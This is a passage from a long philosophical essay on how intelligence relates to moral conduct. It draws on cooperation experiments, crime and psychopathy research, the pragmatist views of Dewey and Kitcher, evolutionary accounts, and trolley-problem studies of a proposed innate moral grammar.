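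A second version of the experiment, with 60 new players, supports them. They cut the chance of another round from 75% to 50%. This is still far above the 8% threshold, but that threshold is calculated for a partner who is willing to cooperate. Suppose instead that each partner either plays grim trigger or always defects. With a 75% chance of continuing, your expected payoff against a grim-trigger partner is 125 if you always defect and 192 if you play grim trigger, a gain of 67. Against a partner who always defects, playing grim trigger loses you 13 in the first round. Starting with cooperation therefore gives a higher expected payoff if more than 13/(67 + 13) of partners, or 16%, are willing to cooperate. With a 50% chance of continuing, the gain shrinks to 21, the loss is still 13, and the required share rises to 13/(21 + 13), or 38%.

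Cooperation fell in both groups in this version, and it seemed to fall faster among the high scorers. The low scorers cooperated more on average, although the difference was only borderline significant in one of the two pairs of sessions. The high scorers' cooperation evidently depended on how many rounds were likely to remain, as one would expect if they were responding to their own prospects. Concern for a partner's earnings should not vary in this way. The high scorers may also have cared about fairness and stopped cooperating once their partners had let them down, and this design can't separate that motive from self-interest.

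Some of the difference between the groups may come from mistakes rather than motives. In *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2021), the same three economists argue that less intelligent players more often make mistakes in carrying out a strategy, for instance by losing track of what happened in the last round. The partner can't tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one and may retaliate, so a few mistakes can ruin cooperation between two well-meaning people.

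That article describes an experiment with 214 people in Heidelberg, some in groups sorted by intelligence score and others in mixed groups. Over the first 20 games, groups of low scorers cooperated about 22 percentage points less often than mixed groups, and groups of high scorers about 10 points more often. The low scorers therefore gained from mixing and the high scorers lost a little. High scorers in mixed groups were also less likely than those in sorted groups to keep cooperating after a partner had defected, perhaps partly because of what they assumed about the other players. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023) found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation, and that high scorers trusted less intelligent partners less.

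People who play a game only once can't expect a later reward for cooperating. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* reports that result from a laboratory experiment. The proposed explanation is that human brains evolved for dealing with people one would meet again, and that intelligent people more readily grasp that a single, anonymous encounter is different. A simpler possibility is that they are better at reading a payoff table. Under either explanation, intelligence helped people see that they could get away with defecting.

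Results from a trust game suggest the opposite. One player decides how much money to send to another, who then decides how much to send back. According to Proto and colleagues' summary of a 2009 experiment by Burks and others, people with higher IQ scores sent more as first players. As second players, they returned more to partners who had been generous and less to those who had not. A selfish second player would return nothing, because the game ends there. So more intelligent people did not simply become more selfish when they had no future dealings to protect. They rewarded good treatment and punished bad treatment, which looks like a sense of fairness.

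### Honesty, crime and callousness

The economists Bradley Ruffle and Yossef Tobol asked Israeli soldiers to roll a die in private and report the number. The higher the number, the earlier they could leave the base. Nobody could prove that any one soldier had lied, but honest reports should average 3.5, so the researchers could estimate how much a group was exaggerating. Soldiers with higher scores on the army's entrance tests were more honest on average. Fear of getting caught can't easily explain this, unless the higher scorers suspected that someone was watching or had more to lose if someone was. They may also have had more comfortable postings and been less desperate to leave.

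Researchers have more data on crime than on any other kind of bad conduct. People convicted of crimes score lower on IQ tests, on average, than other people. One possible reason is that the police catch less intelligent offenders more often. Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva tested this in 1988 with young New Zealanders who reported their own offences in confidence. Delinquents whom the police had never caught scored about as low as those who had been caught, and both groups scored below the non-delinquents. This makes detection an unlikely explanation for ordinary juvenile offending. The study is weaker evidence about fraud or embezzlement, which few thirteen-year-olds can attempt because they usually require a job handling other people's money.

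Family background explains part of the correlation. Thomas Frisell and colleagues compared Swedish men's intelligence scores at conscription with their later convictions for violent crime. Men with lower scores were more likely to have a conviction, but the association was only about half as strong between full brothers, who share parents and usually a neighbourhood. Schooling could explain the rest. A boy who finds lessons hard may leave school early, earn little and spend his time with others in the same position. In that case higher intelligence would keep people out of prison by giving them better alternatives to crime, without making them care more about other people. A criminal record is also only a rough guide to moral conduct, because breaking the law can be right, as when Huck Finn helped Jim escape slavery.

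Measures of callousness come closer to measuring moral concern. Psychopathic traits include a lack of empathy and remorse, manipulativeness and impulsive behaviour. A 2019 meta-analysis by Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found a very small negative correlation between psychopathy and intelligence, although films often portray psychopaths as brilliant. More intelligent people tended to score slightly higher on charm and manipulation and slightly lower on coldness. Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues had earlier found no consistent relation between intelligence and psychopathy, narcissism or Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others for gain).

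### How much the incentives explain

The clearest advantage of intelligence is in repeated dealings where cooperation brings benefits later. In the Warwick experiment, the gap in cooperation was almost 30 percentage points, but it disappeared or reversed when the relationship was likely to be short. The link between low intelligence and crime fits the same pattern, because theft and violence bring quick gains and delayed consequences, though this link is more modest and partly due to family background. Callousness, which has more to do with what people care about than with what they can foresee, hardly correlates with intelligence.

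Foresight is a weaker explanation for the results of the trust game and the soldiers' dice experiment, since neither generosity nor honesty earned participants anything there. They may have brought habits from outside the experiments. In the Warwick sessions, high scorers came to choose cooperation almost instantly but took noticeably longer to choose defection, so cooperating seems to have become automatic after they learned that it benefited them. People who have found over many years that honesty serves them well might likewise stay honest on the rare occasions when it doesn't. That would still be an improvement in their conduct, even if they had learned it out of self-interest.

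## Did intelligence and morality develop together, as pragmatists hold?

Intelligence and morality could have developed together over the history of the species, even if clever people today may behave only slightly better than others. Dewey thought they had. He regarded moral deliberation as intelligence applied to conduct and believed that both grew out of the problems of living with other people.

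### Dewey's answer to Huxley

In 1893 the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, a famous defender of Darwin, surprised his allies by arguing in a lecture on ethics that a society improves by combating the natural process. His reason was that nature works by struggle, while morality works by sympathy and cooperation. He later compared morality to a garden. The gardener pulls up the plants that suit the soil, puts in the ones he wants, and has to keep working or the weeds will come back.

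Dewey replied in *Evolution and Ethics* (1898), accepting Huxley's garden analogy but arguing that Huxley had misread it. The gardener uses one part of nature (water, sunlight, fertiliser) to control another, so he isn't fighting nature. Dewey also argued that "fit" always means fit for particular conditions. Someone who would have done well among tigers may be badly adapted to a village, because a human being's conditions include other people, with their habits, demands and ideals.

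Dewey imagined an early group debating whether to kill its sick and old members to do better against its enemies. One leader objects that looking after them will take food and effort, but will teach the group to plan ahead and to save, and will bind the members so closely that no group without such loyalty could withstand them. Dewey was adapting an idea from the American writer John Fiske, who had argued that the long helplessness of human children made their parents both more affectionate and more careful to provide for the future. On this account, looking after dependants develops foresight and moral feeling together.

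The speech is a thought experiment, and Dewey did not vouch for Fiske's history. Some later evidence fits that history. Primates with longer childhoods tend to have larger brains, though perhaps only because large brains take longer to grow. At Dmanisi in Georgia, archaeologists found a skull about 1.8 million years old whose owner had lost all but one tooth years before dying. If others found soft food for this person, care for the weak began when brains were less than half their present size. But the person may have managed alone, as wild apes with few teeth sometimes do.

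Dewey thought that people differ from other animals in foreseeing what other animals find by chance. In people, he held, instinct became conscious impulse and trial and error became deliberation, and this change was the whole difference between the moral and the non-moral. He also held that education and public opinion do within one lifetime what natural selection does over generations, by encouraging some acts and discouraging others. The two processes are less alike than he allowed, because natural selection favours whatever helps an organism to reproduce, while public opinion encourages whatever the public likes, which may help nobody.

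### Deliberation as rehearsal

People inherit habits and impulses that suited earlier conditions, and these conflict when conditions change. *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) contains Dewey's fullest account of what follows from such conflicts.

Take a nurse whose friend on the ward has given a patient a double dose. The patient seems fine, and the friend asks her not to report it. The nurse habitually stands by her friends and keeps accurate records. Normally she does both without thinking, but now each habit blocks the other, and she has to stop.

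She then tries out each course in her imagination, which Dewey called a "dramatic rehearsal". She pictures saying nothing, her friend's relief, and then a doctor prescribing from a false chart. When she imagines filing a report, she sees her friend's face at the disciplinary meeting. An imagined act can be taken back, so she learns from these failures without living through them.

The imagined scenes attract or repel her now, as real ones would. Dewey insisted on this because he rejected the utilitarian picture, in which she would add up everyone's future pleasures and pains. In the chapter on calculation he argues that nobody can do the sum, since how people will feel depends on their condition at the time and on unforeseeable circumstances. He adds that if a sympathetic man counts other people's pain as pain to himself, he could improve his total just as well by hardening himself until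 it no longer hurt him.

The nurse keeps rehearsing until she finds something she can do wholeheartedly. Perhaps she offers to go with her friend to report the error, and to point out that the two drugs come in nearly identical bottles. Like the woman who gave up on reaching the lake, she has changed her aim. She first wanted to save her friend from punishment, and now she wants a ward where people can admit mistakes.

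Dewey thinks aims generally arise like this. In the chapter on aims, he points out that people began throwing things before there were targets, liked some of the results, and later set up targets to make throwing more interesting. An aim is a foreseen consequence that helps direct what someone is doing, much as a sailor steers by the stars without trying to reach them.

Dewey thought a choice is reasonable when it takes account of all the competing tendencies, and unreasonable when one object fills the imagination and crowds out the rest. He mentions Oliver Cromwell, who worked himself into a rage when he wanted to do something that his conscience would not justify. Reason does not have to defeat desire, in Dewey's view, because the remedy for a dangerous passion is to bring in others. Sympathy checks hatred, and curiosity, caution and respect for other people's freedom keep sympathy from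 turning into meddling. Long practice in thinking does not guarantee this balance. Dewey remarked that people who devote themselves to thought are often unusually thoughtless in their personal relationships, which seems consistent with the surveys of ethics professors.

Conscience develops from the same foresight. When a child acts, the people nearby smile, frown or scold. She learns to expect these reactions much as she learns to expect a burn from fire, and in time she imagines them before acting. Dewey's closing chapter describes this as a community's tribunal moving inside the person. He also thought that customs make people aware of how they depend on each other, and that people with this awareness in turn change the customs.

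In a 1908 lecture, reprinted in *The Influence of Darwin on Philosophy and Other Essays*, Dewey concluded that morality has no separate subject matter or motive. Johnson's case against a moral faculty starts from this conclusion.

Dewey's description of how people deliberate is plausible, and it makes intelligence indispensable to good moral judgement. But foreseeing other people's reactions is just as useful to a blackmailer. Dewey acknowledged that what someone notices depends on character. A considerate man looks out for harm to others, while an executive absorbed in a scheme overlooks it. So intelligence and morality should rise together only where something has already made people care about each other, and an account of their history has to include what made them care.

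### Kitcher's social technology

The philosopher Philip Kitcher offers such an account in *The Ethical Project* (2011). Our ancestors, like chimpanzees today, had some capacity for altruism, by which he means adjusting what you want when you see what someone else wants. But they were unreliable altruists. An ape might share food with an ally in the morning and grab the ally's food in the afternoon. Such lapses cause quarrels, and apes spend much time making peace afterward, which limits how many can live together.

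Human beings found a better remedy when they became able to follow rules. Someone who wants to take all the meat can hold back when they remember that the band has agreed to share it. At first, people probably held back mainly because they feared punishment. Members of a band could then discuss their rules and change them. Kitcher therefore regards ethics as a technology that people invented to remedy failures of altruism and have been improving ever since.

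Most people who have ever lived would have rejected this description. Kitcher (2012) acknowledges in *Précis of The Ethical Project* that they believed their principles came from an authority, usually a being far more powerful than themselves. His theory can explain why this belief was so common, since belief in a god who sees everything deters theft even when no neighbour is watching.

Whether intelligence and morality developed together depends partly on when morality began. Kitcher dates the start of the ethical project to about 50,000 years ago, long after human brains had reached roughly their present size. On his dating, rules could not have driven that growth, though they could still have made people cleverer afterwards by allowing larger groups that pooled more knowledge. In *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, Braddock and Rosenberg (2012) argue that the history of morality starts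 well before Kitcher's date. If they are right, morality had much longer to influence biological evolution.

Adams (2012) thinks Kitcher's most useful contribution is the idea of ethics as a social technology, but that he overlooks how much the function of ethics has changed since it began. Technologies often change function. The earliest writing in Mesopotamia recorded goods such as grain and beer, but we don't judge novels by how well they record goods.

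### Which came first?

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin claimed that the social instincts came first, and that any animal in which they were well marked would acquire a conscience once its intellect was nearly as developed as ours. His explanation depends on memory. A swallow feeding her nestlings in autumn may feel such a strong urge to migrate that she abandons them. If she could picture them dying in the cold once she had arrived, she would feel remorse, because the urge would be gone but she would still be attached to them. The attachment comes from instinct, and intellect would let her compare what she did with what she still cares about.

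Darwin expected very intelligent social animals to have a conscience, but not necessarily one we would admire, because intellect does not determine what a conscience approves. He argued that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

The geneticist Francisco Ayala gave intelligence a larger role. In *The Difference of Being Human* (2010), he argued that moral behaviour requires the ability to foresee the consequences of one's actions, to judge some of them better than others, and to choose between courses of action. In his view, all three abilities come with high intelligence, which evolution favoured for other reasons, such as making tools. The capacity for morality is therefore a by-product of intelligence, much as the redness of blood is a by-product of the molecule that carries oxygen. He attributed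 the content of moral codes to culture.

His three abilities look necessary for morality but not sufficient. A very intelligent octopus that lives alone could foresee what would happen if it raided a crab's burrow, rank the outcomes by how much it would get to eat, and choose the best. It would meet all three conditions, as long as "better" means better for the octopus. To be moral, it would also have to care about or answer to somebody else, and intelligence alone doesn't explain why it would.

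In *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), the psychologist Michael Tomasello traces morality to cooperation. He proposes that by around 400,000 years ago, our ancestors had to forage together or go hungry. A hunter who kept the whole catch would soon have no partners. Partners also had to think in new ways, because each had to keep the shared goal in mind and understand the other's role as well as his own. Someone who sees that the roles are interchangeable can also see that his partner deserves as much as he does. Much later, when groups had grown larger and competed with each other, these understandings between partners became rules for everyone in the group.

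Katharina Hamann, Tomasello and two colleagues tested part of this in 2011. Pairs of small children obtained rewards, with one child getting three and the other getting one. Three-year-olds were more likely to even out the rewards if they had worked together for them than if they had found them or worked side by side. Chimpanzees did not share more after working together. Tomasello would predict this result, although adults have also often told three-year-olds to share.

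In *A Better Ape* (2022), Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell argue that intelligence and morality coevolved, each advancing the other. In their account, sympathy, loyalty and trust allowed our ancestors to live in larger and more peaceful groups. People in these groups could learn skills from many others besides their parents, which gave an advantage to those who learned well. Better learners could in turn hold more complicated norms and argue about them, which made still larger groups possible.

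Darwin and Ayala explain how intelligence contributed to morality. Kumar and Campbell add that morality contributed to intelligence, as Dewey's imaginary leader also claimed. If Ayala is right, our ancestors would have become just as clever with weaker moral feelings, whereas Kumar and Campbell's view implies that they would have trusted each other too little to build up much shared knowledge, and so would have become less clever.

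### What other animals do

Some ingredients of morality need very little intelligence. Worker bees die defending the hive. In a 2011 experiment by Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues, rats learned to open a small cage to free a trapped companion, and often did so even when they could have opened another cage and eaten all the chocolate inside. Jules Masserman and colleagues reported in 1964 that most of their rhesus monkeys went without some food rather than pull a chain that shocked another monkey. The monkeys may simply have found the other's distress unpleasant, but Darwin needed no more than that as a starting point for his account of morality.

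High intelligence doesn't guarantee gentleness. Chimpanzees and bonobos are about equally related to us and roughly as clever as each other, so greater intelligence isn't what made bonobos more peaceful. Michael Wilson and colleagues (2014) collected records from 18 chimpanzee communities and 4 bonobo communities. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees, some only inferred or suspected, and one suspected killing by bonobos. Researchers have watched chimpanzees for longer and in more places, but that can't account for such a large difference.

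Comparisons of apes with children give more support to Tomasello and to Kumar and Campbell. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave a long series of tasks to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause. On social tasks, such as copying a demonstrated solution or following a pointing finger, the children succeeded about twice as often as either kind of ape. This suggests that learning from other people is a large part of what makes human intelligence special. Such learning requires others who are willing to teach, or at least to tolerate being watched.

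Social life could also have made primates cleverer by rewarding deceit. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten, who popularised this idea in *Machiavellian Intelligence* (1988), described a young baboon, whom they called Paul, coming across an adult female digging up a root. He looked around and screamed as if she had attacked him. His mother chased her away, and Paul ate the root. Byrne and Nadia Corp (2004) later found that primate species with a larger neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, had more recorded deceptions relative to how much they had been studied.

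Deception and cooperation are hard to separate as causes of intelligence, because the same skill serves both. A baboon who can predict what his mother will do when he screams could use this to deceive her or to help her. Human language is some evidence that cooperation mattered, since nobody would bother to listen if most of what people said was false. But this evidence applies only to the later stages of human evolution, and manipulation may have mattered more in the earlier ones.

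Brains may also have grown for reasons that had little to do with social life. Alex DeCasien and colleagues (2017) compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, perhaps because they must remember where and when fruit will ripen. But group size is a crude measure of social demands, and no other primate depends on shared knowledge as people do. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against a social explanation of brain size in primates generally than in humans.

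### Rising together across species

Two traits can be closely related across species but unrelated among the members of each species. In these invented figures, the first number is how many puzzles an animal solved, and the second is how many times it helped another animal.

| | Animal 1 | Animal 2 | Animal 3 | Animal 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Species A** | 10, 1 | 10, 3 | 20, 1 | 20, 3 | 15, 2 |
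| **Species B** | 40, 4 | 40, 6 | 50, 4 | 50, 6 | 45, 5 |
| **Species C** | 70, 7 | 70, 9 | 80, 7 | 80, 9 | 75, 8 |

The species averages lie on a straight line, with 3 more helpful acts for every 30 extra puzzles solved, so the correlation across species is 1. Within species A, the two better puzzle-solvers help as often on average as the other two, so the correlation is 0, as it is within B and C. Someone who pooled all twelve animals without noting their species would get a correlation of 720/√(7,500 × 84), or about 0.91, and might wrongly conclude that a cleverer member of species C will be more helpful than its fellow members.

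Coevolution could easily produce the weak relation between intelligence and conduct found among people today, so that relation is no objection to Dewey or to Kumar and Campbell. Over hundreds of thousands of years, trust might make learning more valuable and learning might make trust easier to maintain, so that average intelligence and average moral conduct both rise. Differences among the members of one species can have other causes. One animal may be slow at puzzles because it was ill when young, and another may be unhelpful because its mother was.

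By the same reasoning, it doesn't support them, and comparing species can give them only limited support. Related species inherit many traits from common ancestors, so three species may amount to fewer than three independent pieces of evidence. As far as anyone knows, humans are the only living species with explicit moral rules. Our ancestors also lost most of their body hair at some point while their brains were growing, but nobody concludes that this made them more intelligent. To show that morality and intelligence influenced each other, we need evidence of how one affected the other, not just that both developed over the same period. Studies of how children and apes learn from others provide some, but they can't show the order of events among people who lived hundreds of thousands of years ago.

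### A killer with no problem to solve

Even if morality and intelligence developed together, this would not show that intelligent deliberation leads to what is right. In *Defending Ethical Naturalism*, Ward (2005) describes a common worry about theories like Dewey's, that if children acquire morality by learning to fit into their society, "wrong" may mean only "wrong around here". Ward thinks pragmatists can avoid this conclusion. Whether they can depends on what they count as successful deliberation.

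In *Morality for Humans* (2014), Johnson says that deliberation succeeds when it resolves a conflict among our values and lets us go on. He treats moral principles as hypotheses, which people test by living with them. One reviewer responded with the case of Anwar Congo, a gangster who led a death squad in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, when the army and its allies killed hundreds of thousands of people they accused of being communists. In Joshua Oppenheimer's documentary *The Act of Killing* (2012), Congo demonstrates how he strangled people with wire, because beating them to death had left too much blood. He had solved a problem by experimenting, and the killings brought him money, status and the lasting respect of powerful people, so by Johnson's test his principles seem to have worked.

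Congo's guilt can't be what made his killings wrong, because Adi Zulkadry, who killed alongside him, says he feels none, and Zulkadry's killings were wrong too. Congo says in the film that he has nightmares, and near the end he retches on the rooftop where he used to kill. This may show that he did not really solve his problems, but it doesn't explain why the killings were wrong.

Johnson recommends conscientiousness, which includes a willingness to imagine new solutions, and contrasts it with dogmatism. The reviewer points out that someone who is open-minded rather than dogmatic can still come to care about fewer people. For example, someone from a family with a long tradition of welcoming immigrants might question that tradition, try out the idea that refugees are not her country's concern, and find that it suits her.

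Johnson discusses a related worry about Dewey from the philosopher Colin Koopman. Dewey wrote hundreds of pages on how people solve problems but very little on how something becomes a problem for them. The people in charge of a racist system may feel no conflict, and if deliberation begins only when a habit is blocked, they will never deliberate. Johnson replies that Dewey would have welcomed challenges to such a system. That is probably true, but Koopman's worry is whether Dewey's theory gives anyone a reason to challenge the system.

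Dewey's books contain better replies than Johnson's. In *Human Nature and Conduct* he calls it a "deliberate perversion of intelligence" to pick the one consequence you want and ignore the others. Congo considered his pay and his reputation but ignored what he did to his victims and their families. His deliberation was therefore bad by Dewey's standard, however well it served him.

But Congo knew that his victims died. He gave their deaths no weight, or even counted them as a success. Dewey had asked the utilitarian why a man shouldn't simply harden himself to other people's suffering. The question is just as awkward for Dewey, and his account of right makes it more so. He says in *Human Nature and Conduct* that the authority of right consists in the demands other people make on us and in "the efficacy of their insistencies". Congo's victims could make no demands once they were dead, and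 for decades the survivors in Indonesia could not safely make any.

The most promising reply is in Dewey's 1908 lecture. He observed that every class, trade or gang tends to develop a code that approves of whatever its members already do. He wanted people to answer instead to a whole society whose conscience is its "free and effectively organized intelligence", and he called for relentless publicity about the consequences of every practice. If moral principles are hypotheses, then Congo's were not tested fairly, because he and his friends judged the results and the government silenced the people with the most evidence against them.

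This also helps with Koopman's worry. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), Dewey wrote that the man who wears the shoe knows best where it pinches. People who benefit from an injustice may feel no problem, but those who suffer from it do, and inquirers who do not ask them will miss the problem. Pragmatists can therefore condemn a racist system without waiting for the people in charge to feel uneasy.

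The reply still assumes that what happened to Congo's victims counts against his principles. In a drug trial everyone agrees that a patient's death is a bad result, but Congo would have denied that a communist's death was. Kitcher's theory has the same difficulty. If the function of ethics is to remedy failures of altruism, a code that permits massacre is plainly bad. But *Précis of The Ethical Project* and the book it summarises trace that function to the social costs of those failures. Allen Buchanan objects in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical* (2012) that Kitcher switches between remedying the failures to avoid their costs and remedying them for their own sake. If the point is social peace, the killers may have served it well, since terror can keep a country quiet. If it is not, Kitcher needs to explain why altruism towards everyone matters.

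Pragmatists can accept the premise that everyone affected counts, and defend it as they would any other, by looking at what happens when people live by it and hearing from everyone affected. This defence is circular, because it relies on the premise to decide who should be heard, but defenders of other moral theories also eventually run out of arguments to offer someone who doesn't care about strangers. Pragmatists can't derive the premise from the history of intelligence and morality. Dewey's imaginary leader persuaded his group to look after its weakest members by arguing that this would help them defeat their enemies, but he gave them no reason to spare those enemies.

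## What is the case for a special moral faculty?

Dewey thought that people work out what is right with the same habits, feelings and imagination they use on any other problem. The best-known opposing view compares moral judgement with grammar. English speakers say "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" but never shorten it to "Frank is more foolish than Joe's". Hardly any could explain why, nobody taught them the rule, and even small children follow it. The linguist Noam Chomsky concluded from facts like this that people have an innate language faculty, whose principles limit the languages a child can learn.

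In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls suggested describing the sense of justice the way linguists describe a native speaker's sense of grammar. Linguists look for principles that sort sentences as the speaker would, and these go far beyond the grammar that schools teach. Rawls saw no reason to think that everyday moral precepts would capture people's sense of justice any better than school grammar captures their sense of language.

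The legal scholar John Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, and the psychologists Hauser, Young and Cushman, in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, used this comparison to propose that people have innate, unconscious moral principles. Mikhail calls these principles a universal moral grammar. Hauser and colleagues add that each culture adjusts them, as each language has its own word order. Every culture restricts killing, for example, but some codes of honour have called on a husband to kill an unfaithful wife, while others have called on her relatives to do it.

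### Why moral judgement might resemble grammar

Most people have never considered whether a plumber may read a diary he finds behind a bath, but they can answer at once. They can't have memorised a verdict for every possible act, so they presumably apply general principles to a description of who did what to whom, and why. Swapping the roles can change the verdict. "A mother hits her three-year-old for no reason" and "A three-year-old hits his mother for no reason" describe the same people and the same act, but only the mother's act seems clearly wrong.

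People also follow principles they can't state. Hauser and colleagues compare this to a baseball player running to the right spot to catch a ball without knowing the equation for its path. They call this operative knowledge, as opposed to expressed knowledge, which people can put into words.

Neither observation shows that the principles are innate or specifically moral. A strong chess player can judge a position she has never seen and may be unable to explain her judgment, but she learned to do this from thousands of games. Defenders of a moral grammar therefore also argue that children know more about morality than their experience could have taught them. Chomsky made the same argument about language, and philosophers call it the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

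Mikhail's evidence includes studies of how early children take intentions into account. In one from 1980, three-year-olds heard about a boy who threw a ball that hit his friend, and they thought worse of him if he had meant to hurt the friend than if he had wanted to play. But parents often tell small children "he didn't mean to", so children may learn this distinction from them. Defenders of a moral faculty need a principle that children follow but that nobody around them teaches or can even state. They think they have found one in stories about runaway trolleys.

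### Ned and Oscar

A trolley with failed brakes is heading for five men who can't get off the track in time. Ned is standing by a switch that would send it onto a side track, which loops back to the main track before reaching the five. A heavy man is standing on the loop. If the trolley hits him, it will slow down enough for the five to escape, but he will die.

Oscar faces the same choice, except that the man on his loop is too light to slow the trolley. A heavy object behind the man will stop it. If Oscar throws the switch, the trolley will kill the man and then hit the object.

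Mikhail proposes that people convert such a story into a structured description, step by step, and then apply rules to it.

| Step | Ned | Oscar |
|---|---|---|
| Put the events in order | He throws the switch, the trolley turns, it hits the man, it slows, the five escape. | He throws the switch, the trolley turns, it hits the man, it hits the object, the five escape. |
| Find the causes | Hitting the man saves the five. | Hitting the object saves the five. |
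| Label the effects good or bad | Five people live and one dies. | Five people live and one dies. |
| Infer the intentions | He wants to save the five, and hitting the man is his means. | He wants to save the five, and hitting the object is his means. He foresees that the man will die. |
| Classify the act | Battery as a means | Battery as a side effect |
| Apply the rules | Forbidden | Permissible |

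The story doesn't mention what either man intends. Mikhail thinks people assume, unless they have evidence to the contrary, that an agent is aiming at the good effects, and then work backwards to the means. We can reach the same answer by imagining that the man had not been there, in which case Ned's plan would have failed and Oscar's would have worked.

The rules in the last step come from law and moral philosophy. One prohibits intentional battery, harmful contact with someone who has not consented to it. The other, the principle of double effect, permits an act that causes such harm if the agent does not intend the harm as an end or as a means, the good effects outweigh the bad, and no better option is available. Oscar meets these conditions, but Ned does not, because he intends the collision with the man. Few people have heard of double effect, so Mikhail describes ordinary people as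 intuitive lawyers who apply legal concepts they have never studied.

### What people said online

Hauser and colleagues put these stories on a website, which drew more than 30,000 people from 120 countries in its first year. About 5,000 of them, mostly from English-speaking countries, supplied the data on four trolley cases. The researchers analysed only the first case each person saw, because people might adjust later answers to fit earlier ones.

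| Case | What the person could do to save five people | Judged it permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Denise | Turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person | 89% |
| Frank | Push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path | 11% |
| Ned | Turn the trolley so that it hits a man and slows down | 55% |
| Oscar | Turn the trolley so that it hits an object, killing the man in front of it | 72% |

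The difference between Denise and Frank appeared among men and women, believers and atheists, and people whose education ranged from elementary school to a PhD. Among the national groups large enough to test, only the Irish group, with 16 people, did not show a statistically significant difference.

The researchers then asked people who had judged two cases differently to explain why. They counted an explanation as adequate if the person gave any factual difference between the stories as the reason. Even so, only 30% gave an adequate explanation for Denise and Frank, and 13% for Ned and Oscar. Others said it was a gut feeling, or appealed to the number of lives saved in one case and the wrongness of killing in the other, without explaining why the same consideration didn't decide both.

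*On Misreading the Linguistic Analogy*, by Hauser, Young and Cushman, describes a later study that tested three moral principles on about 300 people, using 18 pairs of stories. The principles were that harm is worse when it results from an action rather than an omission, when it is intended as a means rather than foreseen as a side effect, and when it involves physical contact. People's judgments showed the expected difference in 17 of the pairs. When people explained their answers, 80% identified the difference between action and omission and 60% mentioned contact, but only 30% identified the difference between means and side effects. So the comparison with unconscious grammar fits the principle about means and side effects, known as double effect, much better than it fits the other two.

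The comparison with grammar is loose even for double effect. The principle forbids what Ned does, yet 55% of people approved of it. English speakers do not divide so evenly over whether "Him loves her" is grammatical. Approval was 17 percentage points higher for Oscar's act than for Ned's, which is what we would see if 55 people in 100 approved of both acts, 28 rejected both, and only 17 distinguished between them. Mikhail himself claims only "modest support" for an innate moral faculty.

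The US Office of Research Integrity found in 2012 that Hauser had committed research misconduct in several studies of monkeys and other primates. Those findings did not concern the trolley research, and other teams have found similar patterns. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) put three of the cases to 70,000 people in 42 countries. In every country, people were most willing to accept turning the trolley onto a side track, less willing to accept turning it onto a loop where a man's body would stop it, and least willing to accept pushing a man off the footbridge.

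### Other kinds of dedicated mechanism

People could have evolved specialised mental systems for morality without having a moral grammar. Jonathan Haidt's theory, which compares moral intuitions to taste receptors, is one account of such systems. *Moral Universals* (Bownds, 2007) describes an early version with five innate systems that prepare children to learn certain virtues. Two protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment, and the other three bind groups together.

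Haidt thinks that people usually feel a flash of approval or disgust and look for reasons afterwards. Hauser and colleagues object that the mind must work out what happened before anyone can be outraged by it, since a surgeon and a mugger may both cut a man with a knife. They add that Ned and Oscar both throw a switch, so the horror of laying hands on someone can't explain why people judge them differently. Haidt's theory does better with offences that harm nobody, such as eating a dead pet. Hauser and colleagues concentrated on harm and had only a hunch that their approach would extend to disgusting acts.

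Leda Cosmides and John Tooby proposed a narrower mechanism, for detecting cheats. Their evidence comes from a puzzle by Peter Wason. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. Most people get it wrong when asked which cards they must turn over to see whether the rule is broken. The answer is D and 7. In another version, the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and the cards show beer, Coke, 22 and 16. The logic is the same, but when Richard Griggs and James Cox tried this version on students in 1982, nearly three-quarters correctly chose beer and 16.

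Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because Cosmides got similar results with an invented tribe's rule that only men with a facial tattoo may eat cassava root. She and Tooby concluded that people have a mechanism for spotting those who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. But people also do well with safety rules, such as wearing gloves to clean up blood, which nobody gains by breaking. Cosmides and Tooby attribute this to a second mechanism, for hazards, while their critics think one general ability to reason about permissions and duties would explain both. In any case, a mechanism for detecting cheats would cover only a small part of morality, since a loan shark can recognize who hasn't paid him without recognizing that his terms are unjust.

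In *A Mutualistic Approach to Morality* (2013), Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber try to explain where the sense of fair terms comes from. Like Tomasello, they start from ancestors who needed partners, but they emphasise competition to be chosen as a partner. Suppose that you and a partner gather food worth 10, and that she could find someone else who would split it evenly, but the search would take time and effort worth *c*. She will stay if you offer her at least 5 − *c*, which is 3 when *c* is 2 and 4.5 when *c* is 0.5. Someone who regularly offers more than 5 keeps partners but does worse than those who offer 5. If partners are easy to replace, selection therefore favours people who split the gains evenly after equal work, and in proportion to contributions otherwise.

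A calculating egoist could behave this way too. Baumard and colleagues reply that other people watch and gossip, and that a single slip can ruin someone's reputation, so the safest way to seem fair is to care about fairness for its own sake. Some evidence from children fits their view. In a 2012 study by Baumard and two other colleagues, three- and four-year-olds heard about two girls who were baking cookies until one got bored and left to play. When asked to hand out a large and a small cookie, the children tended to give the large one to the girl who had kept working. The children may have learned this at home, however, since parents also reward effort.

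### Could general abilities produce the same judgements?

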